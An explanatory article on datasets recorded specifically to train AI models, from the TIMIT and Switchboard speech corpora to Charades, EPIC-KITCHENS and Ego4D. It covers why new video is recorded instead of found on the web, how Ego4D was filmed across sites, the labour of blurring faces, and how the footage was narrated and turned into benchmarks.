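# Datasets recorded to train AI: why Ego4D and its successors were made and what collecting them costs

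## What is a purpose-built training dataset?

A purpose-built training dataset is a collection of recordings made to train or test AI models. Some contain speech and others contain video of cooking, carpentry or factory work. The best-documented case is Ego4D, for which 931 people in nine countries wore cameras during their daily lives and recorded 3,670 hours of video (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021). Robot developers have since commissioned collections many times that size.

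These models learn from examples. During training, a computer runs the model on one example after another, each time comparing the output with the right answer and slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. Many well-known models learned mostly from material created for other reasons, chiefly text and pictures on the web. A smaller share of training data comes from people who were asked, and often paid, to produce it.

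A dataset is purpose-built if someone recorded its events so that a model could learn from them. The events themselves may have happened for any reason. A cook may wear a camera while making a dinner he would have made anyway, and an online worker may pretend to put a cup behind a box only because someone commissioned the video. Both videos are purpose-built. Footage that developers record only to test a model also counts.

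### Data that fails the test

Most large video collections start from the web. Sports-1M, for example, consists of 1.1 million YouTube videos of sports (Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *Hollywood in Homes*). People uploaded these videos for viewers, and researchers later downloaded them.

Other data is a by-product of a service. A search company logs what people type and which results they click because it needs those records to run its search engine, and its engineers can then train a ranking model on them. The distinction is less clear if the company starts logging extra data for training, beyond what the service needs, because at least part of the log is then purpose-built.

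ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that greatly influenced image recognition, is a harder case because so much human work went into it. Its creators took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, typed them into several image search engines and collected the results. Search engines were then only about 10% accurate at this, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), so the creators paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to sort the pictures. Workers marked the ones that showed, say, a Burmese cat. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that several people voted on each picture, which was included only if it won a convincing majority. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries.

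Those workers were doing annotation, which means adding labels to material after someone has recorded it. They labeled the images to train models, but whoever photographed the cat did not take the picture for that purpose, so ImageNet is not purpose-built. Purpose-built datasets usually need annotation too, and it can take far more hours than the filming.

Synthetic data is generated by software instead of recorded from real events. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which researchers used a game engine to draw towers of blocks and trained a network to predict from a picture whether a tower would fall.

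Developers often mix these sources. The robot model GR00T N1, for instance, learned from synthetic data, human video and recordings of real robots (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026, *HubEgo-100K*). Such a model contains a robot policy, the part that turns what a robot senses into movements. The most direct way to train a policy is to have it imitate recordings of a robot doing the job. Because the robot can't yet do the job itself, a person has to steer it. Steering it remotely while the system records the movements is called teleoperation. These recordings are clearly purpose-built, because hardly anyone would guide a robot arm through folding a towel for any other reason. They are also slow to make. For one such dataset, DROID, 50 people spent 12 months gathering 350 hours. Developers therefore also try co-training, in which one model learns from human video and robot data together.

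### From reading aloud to unscripted life

The practice dates back at least to the speech corpora of the late 1980s (a corpus is a body of recorded or written language). One of them, TIMIT, is named after Texas Instruments, the electronics company that recorded it, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which transcribed it. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored the work. *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) describes how 630 people sat one at a time in a sound-insulated booth and read ten sentences each off a monitor. The operators asked them to speak naturally and played faint noise through earphones, since people sound odd in a completely dead room. Anyone who mispronounced a word read the sentence again. The finished corpus has 6,300 sentences, about five hours of speech.

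The researchers also controlled what people read. They wrote 450 of the sentences to cover as many pairs of neighbouring speech sounds as they could, and picked another 1,890 from existing texts, including stage plays. Everyone also read the same two sentences, which bring out differences in dialect. One of them was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year".

TIMIT is also an example of how developers divide a dataset. They train the model on a training set and keep back a test set to check whether it has learned something general or only memorised its examples. The TIMIT team put 462 speakers in the training set and 168 in the test set, with no speaker in both. They also advised leaving out the two dialect sentences, because speakers in both sets had read them.

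TIMIT was recorded both to develop models and to study speech sounds for their own sake. *LibriBrain100* (2026), which presents a dataset for decoding speech from brain activity, still recommends TIMIT for work on speech sounds because its speakers vary so much.

People talk differently on the telephone than when they read aloud in a booth. Texas Instruments collected Switchboard in 1990 and 1991 by having strangers phone each other. *Many uses, many annotations for large speech corpora* calls it the first large collection of spontaneous telephone conversation. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD* user's manual describes a typical call. The caller dialled a free number and keyed in a personal code. A computer picked a topic the caller had agreed to discuss, such as gun control or fishing, then looked for someone else who had agreed to the same topic and was available at that hour,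 and rang them. The two could chat until the caller pressed 1 to start the recording. After five or ten minutes, a recorded voice asked them to finish.

Most Switchboard participants earned $5 a call. The manual lists 542 speakers, about 2,430 conversations and over 240 hours, while *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) lists 543 speakers and about 260 hours. Court reporters typed roughly half of the transcripts and temporary staff typed the rest. Marking the start of each word by hand would have cost too much, so a speech recogniser did it.

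Texas Instruments was open about the purpose in its letter to applicants, which began by predicting that computers would one day understand human speech and invited the reader to contribute. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* reports instead that speakers knew only in general terms that the company's speech researchers were interested in the conversations. The two accounts could both be right, because the letter in the manual asks for men only. The company adopted that rule late, after more women than men had volunteered, so earlier callers may have read something vaguer.

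Neither corpus was a fair sample of American speech. In TIMIT, 70% of the readers were men, and most were Texas Instruments staff. Switchboard's callers were unusually well educated, and *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022) reports that both corpora under-represent African American English. Projects still collect read speech as well as conversation. More than 100,000 volunteers have recorded over 20,000 hours of read sentences over the internet for Common Voice, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025).

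Research teams had spent some years filming people in laboratory kitchens when, in 2016, Sigurdsson and colleagues hired online workers to write, film and check videos of ordinary household scenes for a dataset called Charades. One Mechanical Turk worker saw the name of a room, five objects and five actions, and wrote a short script using two of the objects and two of the actions. Another acted it out at home on camera for about 30 seconds. Others then watched the clip and tried to pick its script from a list, so that the team could remove videos that did not match. In a pilot, no one took the filming job until the pay reached $3 a video. Sign-up and performance bonuses later let the team lower the base pay to $1. In total, 267 people on three continents recorded 9,848 videos, or roughly 82 hours.

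Something-Something, which Goyal and colleagues described the following year, reduced the script to a single gesture. The team wrote 174 caption templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]". Workers chose a template, found objects at home, filmed themselves for a few seconds and typed in what the objects were. The label therefore came before the video, instead of after it as usual. In some templates, workers pretended to do something, such as put one object behind another without leaving it there, so that a model had to follow the object and could not rely on the position of the hands. By 2017 the collection had 108,499 clips from 1,133 workers, averaging four seconds each, or about 121 hours in total.

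Their experiments also illustrate pretraining, a first, broad stage of training before developers adapt a model to a particular task. On an easy version of the task with ten classes, a network trained from scratch was wrong 76.5% of the time, while one of the same design pretrained on ImageNet's photographs was wrong 54.7% of the time. Pretraining on found data therefore helped the network classify commissioned clips, but the full task was still hard. The network they tried on all 174 templates got 88.5% of the clips wrong.

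In both of these datasets people performed for the camera. The alternative was to film people going about their lives, using a camera worn on the body, usually the head. This is called egocentric video, and it shows roughly what the wearer sees. For a 2012 dataset called Activities of Daily Living, 20 people had already worn cameras in their own homes. Researchers apparently don't agree on how much instruction makes footage scripted. Sigurdsson and colleagues and Grauman and colleagues call the 2012 footage unscripted, but the makers of EPIC-KITCHENS, the next dataset in this line, class it as scripted.

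EPIC-KITCHENS is a clearer example of a purpose-built dataset. In *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) asked 32 unpaid volunteers in Bristol, Toronto, Catania and Seattle to record with a head-mounted camera whenever they were in their kitchens over three days. The team asked them to be alone and to put away portraits, mirrors and anything else that could identify them, but didn't tell them what to do. The footage therefore shows unscripted behaviour, such as washing a few dishes in the middle of cooking, hunting for things and changing their minds. The volunteers recorded 55 hours in total, an average of 1.7 hours each.

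Afterwards the volunteers watched their own footage and described it aloud, in five languages between them. In this field, a narration is an annotation made up of timed sentences describing what the camera wearer does. Damen and colleagues reasoned that whoever performed an action knows best what it was. They collected 39,596 narrations, one for every 4.9 seconds of video, and Mechanical Turk workers transcribed them and marked where each action began and ended. The volunteers left some actions out, mentioning opening things more often than closing them, probably because their attention had moved on by the time they closed them.

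The enlarged version, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, holds 100 hours from 37 people in 45 kitchens. For *Rescaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2022) asked the original volunteers to record again, and 16 agreed. The extra kitchens came from eight who had moved house and five newcomers. Narrators could now pause the video while they spoke, which greatly increased the number of actions they narrated, from 20 to 56 in two stretches of equal length by the same person.

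The two-year gap also let the team test models trained only on the earlier footage on the new recordings, and accuracy dropped markedly. Adding new footage to the training set helped, but the gains levelled off after about half of it, especially for people the models had never seen. Damen and colleagues concluded that the field needed more diverse data and better models, not just more hours. Their own collection had limited diversity, since every hour came from a kitchen and, according to Grauman and colleagues, egocentric datasets of the period relied largely on graduate students to wear the cameras. The collection was still the longest egocentric dataset available when Ego4D appeared.

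## Why record new video when so much already exists?

When Ego4D appeared, researchers could already download far more video than its camera wearers had recorded. For *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) had collected 134,472 hours of instructional video from YouTube, about 37 times as much.

Most existing video is a poor match for what a robot has to work with, and the same is true for augmented-reality glasses, which overlay information on the wearer's view. Software can fill some of the gaps by estimating shapes, distances and movements from ordinary video, but it can't recover what no camera or sensor recorded, or supply the consent of the people on screen. The case for new recording is therefore strong for eye movements, the dull stretches that uploaders leave out, and identifiable faces and voices. It is weaker for household chores, because a great many videos of them are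 already online. The question is still open for exact hand positions, because the teams that made some of the most precise recordings have not yet measured how much the precision helps a robot.

### The wearer's viewpoint

Most web video shows someone from across the room, but a camera on a robot or in a pair of glasses moves with the robot or the wearer's head. Grauman and colleagues point out that web video also had a photographer who picked the moment and framed the shot. A head-mounted camera records whatever is in front of it, often blurred or at an odd angle, and models pretrained on third-person video perform poorly on this kind of footage.

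A head camera often captures the hands and the objects they handle at close range, according to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026). But *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists three faults: hands hide the objects, fast head movements blur the picture, and the view changes from one device to the next.

Software can partly convert third-person video to a first-person viewpoint. *EgoInfinity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs hands and objects in three dimensions from internet clips, then recalculates their positions relative to the person doing the task. It outputs coordinates and does not generate first-person images, because a model that did so would have to invent whatever the original camera missed. The method also needs footage from a roughly still camera, which is common in tutorials.

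Some first-person video is already on the web. Deng and Zhou (2026), in *HumanNet*, compiled links to it while assembling a collection of a million hours. Viewpoint is therefore a decisive reason to record only if a developer needs more first-person footage than people have uploaded, or footage from a particular camera.

### Long stretches without cuts

A typical raw clip in Ego4D lasts eight minutes, compared with the ten seconds common in third-person datasets, and participants wore the camera for one to ten hours at a time. Web videos can also be long. Those in HowTo100M average 6.5 minutes, but Miech and colleagues cut them at each line of subtitles, so the dataset's clips last about four seconds.

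The bigger difference is what uploaders leave out. *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions* (Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) examines home-life videos in which short bits of activity sit between pans around a well-kept house and monologues to the camera. Software can't restore minutes that nobody filmed or that an editor deleted. Those minutes matter for glasses that are supposed to keep track of where the wearer put something down, and one group of Ego4D's tests measures whether models can answer such questions about the wearer's past. Even Ego4D doesn't cover whole days. Batteries ran out, so the footage is weighted towards the more active parts of the day.

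The length of a video seems to matter less for training robots. For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) had employees wear cameras during shifts of six to twelve hours. Annotators then removed idle time and walking and cut the rest into episodes with a median length of 17.8 seconds. Tutorial videos could also supply clips of that length.

### Gaze, motion and depth

An ordinary video file holds pictures and perhaps sound, while purpose-built recordings can include data from other sensors. Of Ego4D's 3,670 hours, 836 come with motion sensor readings, 491 with 3D scans of the surroundings, 80 with stereo video from two lenses side by side, and 45 with eye tracking. At least 60% of the footage has none of the four.

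Processing can recover some of the information missing from existing video. Wang and colleagues estimate depth from single-camera clips, and Deng and Zhou estimate the camera's path when first-person footage is steady enough. Gaze is much harder to recover because a camera on someone's forehead doesn't film their eyes. A model can predict what the wearer was looking at, but checking the prediction requires a recording of their actual eye movements.

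New recording helps only if it includes the right sensors. The workers whom Hughes and colleagues recorded, for example, wore no touch or force sensors, so a robot that learns from their footage has to work out from the images alone when a hand is touching something and how hard it is pressing.

### Where the hands are

To copy a person's movements, a robot needs the positions of the hands in metres. A single picture doesn't show how far away a hand is, because a hand 40 cm from the lens looks the same as one twice as large at 80 cm. Software therefore estimates the distance using a typical hand size learned from examples. If that size is 10% larger than the real hand, the estimated distance is 10% too great, an error of 6.5 cm at 0.65 m. Moving the camera doesn't help by itself, because the distance it moved is also unknown.

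Two cameras a known distance apart can measure an object's distance the way two eyes do. If you hold a finger in front of your face and close one eye and then the other, the finger appears to jump sideways, and it jumps further the closer it is. Engineers call the equivalent shift between two camera images disparity. In the simplest case, the distance is z = fb/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the cameras (the baseline), and d is the disparity in pixels.

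*RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a hat with six cameras. The front pair sits 86.8 mm apart, and the focal length is about 610 pixels, so an object 0.65 m away shifts by about 81 pixels between the two images. If the software misjudges that shift by one pixel, the distance is off by about 8 mm, which Ali and colleagues round to a centimetre. Hughes and colleagues compare this error to the margin a simple two-fingered gripper has when grasping. The error per pixel is about z²/(fb), where z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length and b is the distance between the cameras, so it grows with the square of the distance to the object and reaches about 3 cm at 1.3 m.

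The method depends on calibration, which means measuring the lenses and the exact position of each camera. The baseline, or distance between the cameras, can't be worked out from the images alone, because the pictures would be identical if the scene and the baseline were both twice as large. Heat and mechanical stress also change the angles between cameras after the hats leave the factory. Ali and colleagues found a typical twist of half a degree, and the changes across their hats caused depth errors of one to two centimetres at working distance. They correct the angles for every session by matching the same details in different cameras' images. On a test board at a known position, this cut the average depth error within arm's reach from 2.3% to 1.1%.

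Recording new video does not guarantee accurate hand labels. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) divides large first-person datasets into those with accurate hand positions but little variety, and those with natural movement but poor hand labels, such as Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS.

Existing video can supply some of the data that robots need. Wang and colleagues built a system that starts from a clip and its description. One model estimates the scale of the scene from its appearance, another fits a 3D hand, and others find the object, reconstruct its shape and track it. Tracking tends to drift or fail when fingers cover the object, so once the hand has a grip, the system treats the two as one rigid piece. Wang and colleagues used the output to teach real robots to grasp, cut, wipe and pour. The scale is still an educated guess, but it is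 apparently accurate enough for some tasks.

It is unclear how much a robot improves when its training labels are measured rather than guessed. Ali and colleagues say they have not measured how much a centimetre of accuracy improves a robot policy, and Hughes and colleagues call it an open question for the field. The two teams overlap and the hat is for sale, so they stand to benefit if precision matters. Their own hand labels are also estimates, with the largest errors where the gripped object hides the fingers. However precise the labels are, a person's hands produce no robot commands, so developers who need those still use teleoperation.

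### Chores and paid work

Sigurdsson and colleagues paid people to film themselves at home because they thought the web had few videos of ordinary life. They argued that boring videos attract no viewers, so nobody has a reason to upload them. A search for someone opening a refrigerator or drinking from a cup returned entertaining, atypical clips.

Fouhey and colleagues replied a year later that the clips exist but nobody labels them. Someone opening a microwave is more likely to appear in a video called "my morning routine" than in one titled "opening a microwave". The team therefore searched lifestyle vlogs, in which people film their daily lives, for everyday actions. Only 23% of the 216,000 videos they found were relevant, so they used thumbnail images to filter the results. They then split the remaining videos into shots, dropped the ones with a moving camera or someone just talking,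 and had workers check the rest.

This left 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders, a little over 14 days of footage. The team got 296 clips of people using a microwave without searching for them, compared with two in Charades. Across 15 kinds of object, they had on average five times as many examples as the largest earlier dataset, and Charades had more only for doors. Raw material is also plentiful. *Identifying Visible Actions in Lifestyle Vlogs* (2019) estimates that YouTube has tens of millions of such vlogs and counts about thirty different visible actions in five minutes of video.

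Shan, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Human Hands in Contact at Internet Scale*, took the same approach further with a dataset called 100 Days of Hands. They ran 13,200 searches in eleven categories, including furniture assembly, gardening and repairs, and got about 6.5 million results. They then used models to pick out the videos likely to show hands at work, based only on thumbnails. The final dataset has 27,300 videos lasting 131 days, or roughly 3,100 hours, not far short of Ego4D. In 100,000 frames, annotators drew a box around each hand, marked it as left or right, and recorded what, if anything, it was touching. A model trained on these labels could find hands in other footage, which shows that labels missing from found video can be added later. However, the boxes mark where a hand is in the picture without giving its distance from the camera.

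Some people do upload videos of household life, so the argument that nobody does was too strong, but these vlogs have limits. Fouhey and colleagues collected only indoor scenes filmed from outside the action, often from a tripod, and they concede that the routines are partly for show. Even if someone gets up at seven only for the camera, though, the way they pour coffee is still realistic.

The need for footage of paid work is probably a better reason to record new video. Hughes and colleagues filmed people sewing garments on industrial machines, tying steel reinforcing bars and harvesting onions, and few of those workers would have had a reason to film their shifts. Deng and Zhou also recorded some video to cover activities and settings that are hard to find on public platforms. But neither team reports how much footage of such work is online, and the microwave clips show that a failed search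 is weak evidence that footage doesn't exist.

### Faces and voices

Researchers who record new video can ask the people in it for consent, which blurring faces in existing video can't replace. In 612 hours of Ego4D, people consented to leave their faces unblurred. Participants at five sites who had also agreed to share their conversations took part in social activities such as games, so that researchers could test whether models follow who is talking to whom. Blurring their faces would have removed much of what the researchers wanted to study. Someone collecting web video could in principle contact everyone on screen for consent, but that would be slow even for one street scene. Deng and Zhou acknowledge that third-person footage may show identifiable people in activities they never meant to be used for machine learning.

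Some developers don't need this permission. Hughes and colleagues recorded manual work without sound and blurred the faces, because they were interested in the hands.

### Web video and simulation as substitutes

HowTo100M shows that existing video can supply a large captioned dataset without paid annotation. Miech and colleagues took 23,611 practical tasks, such as pruning a tree, from the advice site WikiHow and searched YouTube for each one with "how to" in front. From the top 200 results for each search, they kept only videos that had English subtitles, at least 100 views and at least 100 words, and that lasted no more than 2,000 seconds. This left 1.22 million videos, and their subtitles provided captions for 136 million clips.

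Many of the pairs match poorly. In a sample of 400, only 51% of the captions mentioned an object or action visible in the clip, because presenters also describe a step before doing it or ask viewers to subscribe. Still, a model trained on the collection matched text to instructional video better than models trained on much smaller, hand-labelled datasets. Trying to select the good pairs during training did not improve the results. Quantity can make up for poor labels when the aim is to connect words with pictures, but a robot reaching for a cup can tolerate less error.

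Simulation requires no cameras. A developer builds a virtual kitchen and a virtual robot, and the software has the exact position of everything in it. Generating extra hours takes only computing, but Ali and colleagues note that more variety takes more engineering. Simulation is also useful for processing real video. Wang and colleagues needed their system to work out where a robot's body should be for its hands to follow a person's. They trained that part entirely on simulated movements, adding tracking errors and hidden hands so that it would still work with bad estimates from real clips.

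HumanNet combines found and purpose-built video. Deng and Zhou drew on video platforms, web search engines, existing open datasets and their own recordings, but they don't report hours for any of these sources. The first-person datasets whose lengths they list for comparison total about 28,000 hours, so even if HumanNet contained all of them, they would make up less than 3% of its million hours. Deng and Zhou also describe their method as a way of turning internet video into training data, so most of the collection is presumably found video.

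Its hand and body positions are also mostly estimated. Deng and Zhou label a clip robot-ready if more than 60% of its frames are valid and they can transfer the estimated movement to a standard humanoid skeleton with an error below 15 mm. That error appears to measure how closely the skeleton follows the estimate, which could itself be more than 15 mm from where the person's hands really were.

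## How was Ego4D recorded, and what work followed?

Ego4D started at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta during the project. The company's AI researchers brought in 13 universities, one of which had already made EPIC-KITCHENS, the dataset that the University of Bristol's *Ego4D dataset release* says inspired Ego4D. Meta AI's *Egocentric Live 4D Perception (Ego4D)* (2021) gives the long-term aim as more useful AI assistants and home robots. As in EPIC-KITCHENS, most wearers took a camera home, but they recorded much more than cooking.

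The 14 teams recorded in 74 places in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, India, Japan, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Colombia and Rwanda. When they announced the project in October 2021, they had 3,025 hours of video from 855 people. By the public release in February 2022, they had 3,670 hours. Grauman and colleagues count 931 camera wearers, while the Ego4D Consortium's website and *The Ego4D Dataset*, a web page by one of the researchers, both give 923, and neither explains the difference.

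Grauman and colleagues first described Ego4D as two years of work, then as three in the longer 2025 journal version of their paper. Facebook filmed its share in 2019, and the team in Colombia was still recording in August 2021.

Each site needed approval from its own ethics board before it could recruit anyone. Each review took months, according to slides by the project's leader, Grauman (2023). The boards decided separately, which is one reason procedures differ so much from site to site.

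### Choosing what to film

Grauman and colleagues had robots and augmented-reality glasses in mind, so they wanted footage of what people spend most of their time doing. They based their list of activities on a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of how people use their time. It covers housework, leisure, travel, errands and paid work, with examples such as walking the dog and making coffee at the office.

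The teams took broad categories of daily activity from an American survey and filled in the details locally. In India, people filmed themselves making bricks by hand. The team in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, made a point of recording people washing clothes by hand, because many people there do their laundry that way.

The teams also had to decide how much to tell the wearers. Detailed instructions would have made them perform, as in Charades, where online workers acted out short scripts. Without guidance, the recordings might have missed large parts of the list. Grauman and colleagues compromised by recruiting people whose normal lives covered different parts of the list and letting them choose what to record. They asked wearers to keep the camera on for at least as long as the battery lasted, so that activities could run their natural course.

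The recording sites chose participants and activities in different ways. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh recruited carpenters, mechanics, landscapers and tree surgeons, and recorded over 500 hours with no graduate students among the participants. Bristol asked each person for at least two hours spread over four activities they already did. It limited driving to 30 minutes and cooking to an hour and a half so that no one handed in only one of these. At the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, people picked at least two activities from a list. The finished collection covers 136 kinds of situation, but the 14 most common make up 70% of the footage.

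The main exception was the social footage. The researchers chose an activity and asked groups of friends or relatives to do it together, but the conversation was unscripted. Georgia Tech's 19 participants, for example, ate, drank and played bluffing games such as One Night Ultimate Werewolf in their own homes.

Wearing a camera may change how people behave, but Grauman and colleagues say that most wearers began to forget it after five to ten minutes. A short recording could therefore end before the wearer relaxed. The original paper gave eight minutes as the typical length of a raw clip, but the journal version gives 20 minutes to an hour, with an average of about 24 minutes over 9,645 videos. Cameras often save one long recording as several files, which may explain the change.

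The journal version also reports interviews with 16 of the 931 wearers, a small sample. Some had found the camera awkward at first, and some had felt anxious about their performance, particularly when filming their own professional work. Grauman and colleagues don't describe any measurement behind the figure of five to ten minutes, so the claim is plausible but rests on the researchers' impressions.

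### Seven kinds of camera

If all the footage had come from one camera, a model could have come to depend on that camera's angle and picture quality, and then failed on any other. The teams therefore used seven makes. (The journal version also mentions 14 devices, apparently counting each GoPro model separately.)

The choice of camera affects what a model can learn. A GoPro strapped to the head and tilted down gives a sharp view of the hands. Vuzix Blade smart glasses film from eye level but miss what the hands do close to the body. Indiana University used four kinds of camera because each had a drawback. One pair of glasses had a wide view, another could tilt up and down, and a camera on a headband suited people who wore prescription glasses. The fourth, from Pupil Labs, tracked the wearer's eyes but was so expensive that the team had only two.

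Only Indiana and Georgia Tech recorded eye movements, which is why so little of Ego4D includes them. The journal version lowers the amount of footage with eye tracking from 45 hours to 33 and raises the amount with motion sensor readings from 836 hours to 866. It gives no reason for either change.

### Four sites compared

The pandemic began soon after most sites had started planning, and many teams could no longer meet the people they recruited. The teams organised the work in different ways, as four of the sites show.

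| Site | Camera wearers | Hours | Hours per wearer | Where they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 138 | 660.5 | 4.8 | Everyday settings in five Indian states |
| Bristol | 82 | 262 | 3.2 | At home, at work and outdoors in the UK |
| Tokyo | 81 | 141 | 1.7 | Their own kitchens or a university laboratory |
| Facebook Reality Labs | 206 | 400 | 1.9 | Staged flats and shops near Seattle |

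The team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad couldn't travel, so it found coordinators in different parts of India, shipped them several cameras each and explained the procedure remotely. The coordinators recruited people nearby and sent the footage and signed consent forms back to Hyderabad, where staff checked every video for sensitive content. The team collected more footage this way than any other site. The camera wearers were aged 18 to 84 and included people whom a university would rarely recruit, such as blacksmiths and farmers. But two-thirds of the wearers were men, and 108 of the 138 described themselves as southern Indian.

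Bristol dealt with each person directly. Someone who answered an advert received an information sheet, then had a video call with a researcher to ask questions and agree on activities. After the person signed a consent form, the team posted a camera and, when it arrived, explained how to use it in a second call. The wearer had two weeks to record and upload the footage, which a researcher then checked for lighting and camera angle. The team sent cameras to nine cities and to one participant on the island of North Uist, off the west coast of Scotland. This produced about three hours of video per person.

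The University of Tokyo recruited participants through a temporary employment agency, which made it easy to balance the sample. There were 41 men and 40 women, from their twenties to their sixties. They did only two kinds of activity. Half cooked at home without a script, and the others came to the laboratory to do handicrafts such as origami, woodwork and model kits.

Reality Labs, Facebook's research division for virtual and augmented reality, recruited people from the Seattle area through a contractor. Reality Labs set up four flats, a clothes shop and a grocery shop inside its research laboratories and asked participants to shop, cook, exercise and pay bills there as naturally as they could. The bills and emails were fake, and participants made video calls only to each other, so no outsider's details got into the footage. The lab could also scan three of the flats in 3D, which would have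 been much harder in hundreds of private homes.

Meta AI described these 400 hours as a supplement to the universities' recordings. Its announcement of the public release, *Advancing first-person perception with 2022 Ego4D challenge* (2022), called Ego4D's footage unscripted and "in the wild" without mentioning these hours, but Grauman and colleagues describe only the vast majority of the footage that way. If Tokyo's 51 hours of handicrafts count too, about 12% of Ego4D was recorded in rooms the researchers provided.

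It is hard to tell which arrangement worked best. Hyderabad collected almost three times as much footage per person as Tokyo, but the two sites asked participants for different things, and neither reports how many hours its staff spent on recruiting and training.

### Removing faces, addresses and number plates

The teams left faces and voices unaltered wherever everyone on screen had agreed to be identifiable. These recordings include all of Reality Labs' video and the social recordings. Grauman and colleagues put the conversational footage at about 764 hours, a fifth of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the only 612 hours they had earlier listed as having unblurred faces.

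The universities had to screen everything else for details that could identify someone. Removing or blurring these details is called de-identification. A video of a person knitting alone at home may need no changes. Other videos show a bystander (someone filmed who hadn't joined the project), a parked car, an address on an envelope or the wearer's face in a mirror. Practice also varied, and the University of Minnesota's ethics board let the team record passers-by in public without asking them.

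According to the Ego4D Consortium's website, the teams de-identified most of the videos before release. In Bristol, 36% of the videos needed some blurring, so if Bristol is typical, the teams probably checked most of the videos and blurred a minority.

The Pittsburgh team at Carnegie Mellon reported how much labour each step took for 500 hours of video. Reviewers first went through all of it and marked the videos that contained faces, number plates, credit cards and similar details. This took 250 hours, so they must have watched at about double speed. Commercial software then drew boxes around the faces and plates it found. It sometimes boxed things that were neither, and people spent 115 hours removing these mistakes from 115 hours of video.

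They spent another 115 hours watching the same amount of footage for anything the software had missed. There were gaps in 35 hours of it, and fixing them took 50 hours. A reviewer drew a box around each missed face or object, a tracking program carried the box forward from frame to frame, and the reviewer checked that it had stayed in place. Once the blurring was finished, a last check of all 500 hours took 250 more. The total is:

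250 + 115 + 115 + 50 + 250 = 780 hours of labour

The work took 1.56 hours of labour for each of the 500 hours of video. Almost two-thirds of it went on the two checks of the whole collection, which the team would have needed even if there had been hardly anything to blur. The other 280 hours went on the 115 hours of video that contained something sensitive, or about 2.4 hours of labour per hour of video.

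Blurring identifying details in outdoor video could take ten times the video's length, because busy pavements are full of faces and the software didn't look for names, phone screens or tattoos. People had to find those and blur them frame by frame.

About 2,900 hours of the dataset's video lie outside the conversational footage. By a rough estimate, de-identifying them would take 4,500 hours of labour at Pittsburgh's rate, or 29,000 if all the video were as difficult as the worst street scenes. Even the higher figure would be less than an eighth of the time people spent on annotation.

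### Describing every hour in words

Over 300 professional annotators in Lagos and Nairobi labelled the video. They started with narration because the researchers needed to know what was in 3,670 hours of unscripted footage before deciding what else to label.

Software cut the videos into clips of up to five minutes. An annotator watched a clip once and summed it up in one to three sentences, then watched it again, pausing to write a short sentence whenever something happened. The instructions were to imagine describing the video over the phone to a friend who couldn't see it. In these sentences, C stands for the camera wearer, as in "C picks up the detergent". A second annotator did the same for each clip without seeing the first one's work.

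Ego4D's narrators were strangers to the camera wearers and sometimes had to guess, unlike the EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers, who narrated their own footage. Each clip has two independent narrations, which makes it less likely that an action goes unmentioned. The researchers kept both without trying to settle disagreements, because none of their tests uses the narrations as the right answers.

The annotators wrote 3.85 million sentences, averaging 13.2 per minute of video. The rate depended heavily on the activity. One video of someone watching television has about one sentence every six minutes, while one of someone harvesting crops has more than one a second. The average and the total don't quite match, because 13.2 sentences a minute over 3,670 hours would be only 2.9 million. Perhaps Grauman and colleagues averaged the rates of individual videos, which would give a short video as much weight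 as a long one.

Once the narrations were finished, the researchers could search the footage by text. The narrations contained 1,772 different verbs and 4,336 nouns. The researchers merged words with similar meanings, such as cut, chop and slice, into a standard list of 115 verbs and 478 nouns.

They also used the text to pick videos worth labelling further. For a test of whether a model can remember where an object was, a video of someone sitting at a desk is too easy. The team therefore listed verbs that suggest moving around, such as walk, climb and enter, and measured how evenly each video's narration used them. The measure is called entropy:

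H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is verb i's share of all the movement verbs in the narration. The entropy H is zero if only one of these verbs appears, and it rises as more of them appear in more equal numbers. In videos with entropy near zero, the wearer had usually stayed in one place, so the team preferred videos with higher entropy.

### What the models have to do

Ego4D comes with five benchmarks, or standard tests, for which the annotators supplied the right answers. Together the benchmarks contain 16 tasks, most of which needed their own kind of annotation.

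In Ego4D's episodic memory task, a model is given a question about the wearer's past, such as "What did I put in the drawer?", and has to find the part of the video that shows the answer rather than reply in words. Annotators wrote the questions after watching clips of 8 to 20 minutes, working from 13 templates that they reworded to vary the phrasing. They had to discard or reword a question if its answer appeared in several separate parts of the video.

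In another version, the model gets a picture of an object and has to find where it last appeared. In a third, the model has to find every occurrence of an activity from a list of 110. Three people labelled each clip for this third version, and the team combined their answers.

The hands and objects benchmark covers physical changes, such as a piece of wood being cut in two. Annotators watched eight-second snippets and picked the frame in which the change began and could no longer easily be undone. They also picked one earlier frame and one later frame, then drew boxes around the hands, tools and objects in all three.

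Two benchmarks deal with conversation. In audio-visual diarization, a model works out who said what and when. In the social benchmark, it judges whether a person on screen is looking at the camera wearer or talking to them. Both use the same 572 five-minute clips, which total 47.7 hours. Annotators corrected the boxes that software had drawn around faces, labeled each speaker and marked when they started and stopped talking. They transcribed the speech in several passes because people often talked over each other.

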